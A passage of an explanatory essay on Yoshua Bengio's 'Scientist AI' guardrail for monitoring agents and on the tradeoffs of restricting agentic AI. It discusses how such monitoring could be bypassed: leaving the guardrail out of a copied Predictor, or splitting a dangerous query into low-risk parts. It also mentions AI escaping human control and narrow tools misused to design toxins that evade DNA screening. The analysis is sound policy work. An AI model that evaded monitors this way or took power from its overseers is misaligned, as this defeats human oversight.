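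Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his research had made him much more optimistic about AI safety. But according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero had not settled on a product by July. It wants to start with a guardrail for other companies' models and may later build an alternative to ChatGPT.

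A guardrail complements frontier agents, because companies need one only if they use agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. If this worked well, it would make agents safer and so weaken the case for restricting them. But Bengio does not think the problem is solved. He told CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that companies should stop developing ever more capable systems.

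A limit on training compute could stop Scientist AI too. Bengio says that Scientist AI, as a guardrail, must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and he hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of frontier models (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). To allow it, legislators would have to exempt it on the basis of its design. Inspectors would need access to the training process, because Bengio and his colleagues say that outsiders can hardly verify the key requirement by testing the finished system's answers.

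### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that users will abandon tools for agents unless the agents are considerably worse. His economic argument starts from *Amdahl's law*, under which the slowest step limits how much a process can speed up. If human approval takes half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. As AI improves, the human accounts for more of the delay, and removing the human becomes more attractive. People may also stop improving the results much. Human players once improved on chess programs' choices, but by about 2007 teams of humans and programs were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes.

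Branwen's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no actions, so in principle it should never do worse. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The economic argument seems stronger. Many of Branwen's examples of useful agency are choices inside a computation, such as which part of a sentence to focus on. Scientist AI could make those choices without acting in the world. Today's models also get much of their knowledge from predicting text. But training models to act has clearly helped with some work. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2 per cent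 to 71.7 per cent during 2024, as developers rewarded models for sequences of actions that solved problems. The later score came from a more carefully checked subset of the test, so the two are not strictly comparable.

If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says AI companies are making their models more like agents because customers want it. In Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio says society does not need agents to benefit from AI, but he accepts that most leading laboratories are still betting on them, partly for quick profits. If Branwen is right about demand, tool AI would replace agents only under an effective restriction on agents. Good tools would reduce what users lose under that restriction, but most buyers would not choose them without it.

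### What patients and firms would lose

A patient wants a drug that works and has no reason to care what kind of AI helped to find it. Amdahl's law also limits what a frontier agent can add, because faster laboratory work doesn't shorten trials and approval. Suppose a drug takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and approval. If narrow tools halved the laboratory work, the drug would arrive after 8.5 years. If a frontier agent did that work instantly, the drug would arrive after seven years, so switching to narrow tools would delay it by 18 months.

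That could still mean many deaths, and the example may understate the loss because most drug candidates fail in trials, so a system that chose better candidates could do far more than save laboratory time. No test has compared frontier agents with the best narrow tools over the whole process. Patients would probably put up little political resistance, though, because few would learn that a drug could have arrived sooner.

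Firms know more about what they are losing. If a tool cuts a ten-hour task to two hours of human checking, the firm works five times as fast. A better tool cannot increase that speed while the checking still takes two hours, but an agent that worked unchecked could. Firms limited to such tools therefore lose most on work they could safely leave to an agent, such as routine programming with automatic tests. Where mistakes are expensive, they would keep the human check anyway and so lose less. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, which gives companies another reason to prefer systems they can check.

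### Buyers who want to be ahead

Governments and AI laboratories often want to be ahead of a rival, and no weaker system can give them that if the rival keeps the stronger one. Suppose that two countries' best systems have capabilities of 100 and 95, and that tool AI reaches 60:

| Who is restricted | Country A | Country B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 0 |
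| Only A | 60 | 95 | −35 |

A firm in country A loses 40 in capability whether or not the restriction also binds country B. If A's government cares only about its lead over B, it loses 5 if both countries accept the restriction and 40 if A accepts alone. Its loss from a joint restriction depends mainly on how far ahead A was, so a better substitute does little to reduce it. B's government would gain 5 from a joint restriction, so it should be easier to persuade.

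Negotiators can bargain over relative position directly. The Washington Treaty gave Britain and the United States equal battleship tonnage and Japan three-fifths as much. AI capability is much harder to measure than tonnage, and a country that suspected cheating would have to weigh the whole 40 points. Laboratories face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Aguirre thinks governments are mistaken about what they would gain by winning the AI race. He argues that uncontrolled powerful AI would take power away from the country that built it, and he describes the race between the United States and China as one to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". If he is right, a government loses nothing by giving up the race. He proposes that the United States spend heavily on secure software, hardware controls and scientific tools, which would also make the country safer. His claim about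 superintelligence is so far only an argument, and a government that believed it could control such a system would not find tool AI an adequate substitute.

### How the dangers could return

People can misuse narrow systems to do serious harm. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a drug-design program. The program normally penalised toxic molecules, but the scientists made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

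In a more recent example, from biology, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in October 2025 that specialised protein-design programs could redesign known toxins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. Neither team made the substances, and making them would take skills and equipment that the programs do not provide. But if a restriction on frontier AI is meant to prevent chemical or biological attacks, narrow design tools could still allow a good part of that harm.

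Aguirre accepts this risk and calls for strong restrictions on which AI systems companies may release for anyone to download, because users can usually remove the built-in safety measures. He considers his tools "probably manageable" if they stay about as powerful as today's best systems. Most narrow systems should bring back very little of the other dangers, such as an AI escaping human control.

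The same may not be true of a very capable Predictor, because a programmer could build an agent around it even if the Predictor had no goals of its own. One program would suggest possible actions, the Predictor would estimate how likely each was to achieve the programmer's goal, and a third program would carry out the best one and repeat the process. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out such uses, and their argument does not cover human misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

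This design would put any agency in separate code that people can read, and the guardrail would check each action. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden inside a neural network, but it helps only if whoever runs the system wants the actions checked. Somebody who obtained a copy of the Predictor could leave the guardrail out.

Even with the guardrail, a user could split a dangerous question into many that each raise the risk only slightly. The paper recognises that individually acceptable answers can be dangerous together. It suggests that the system could keep a running budget for total risk, but leaves the budget's design to future work.
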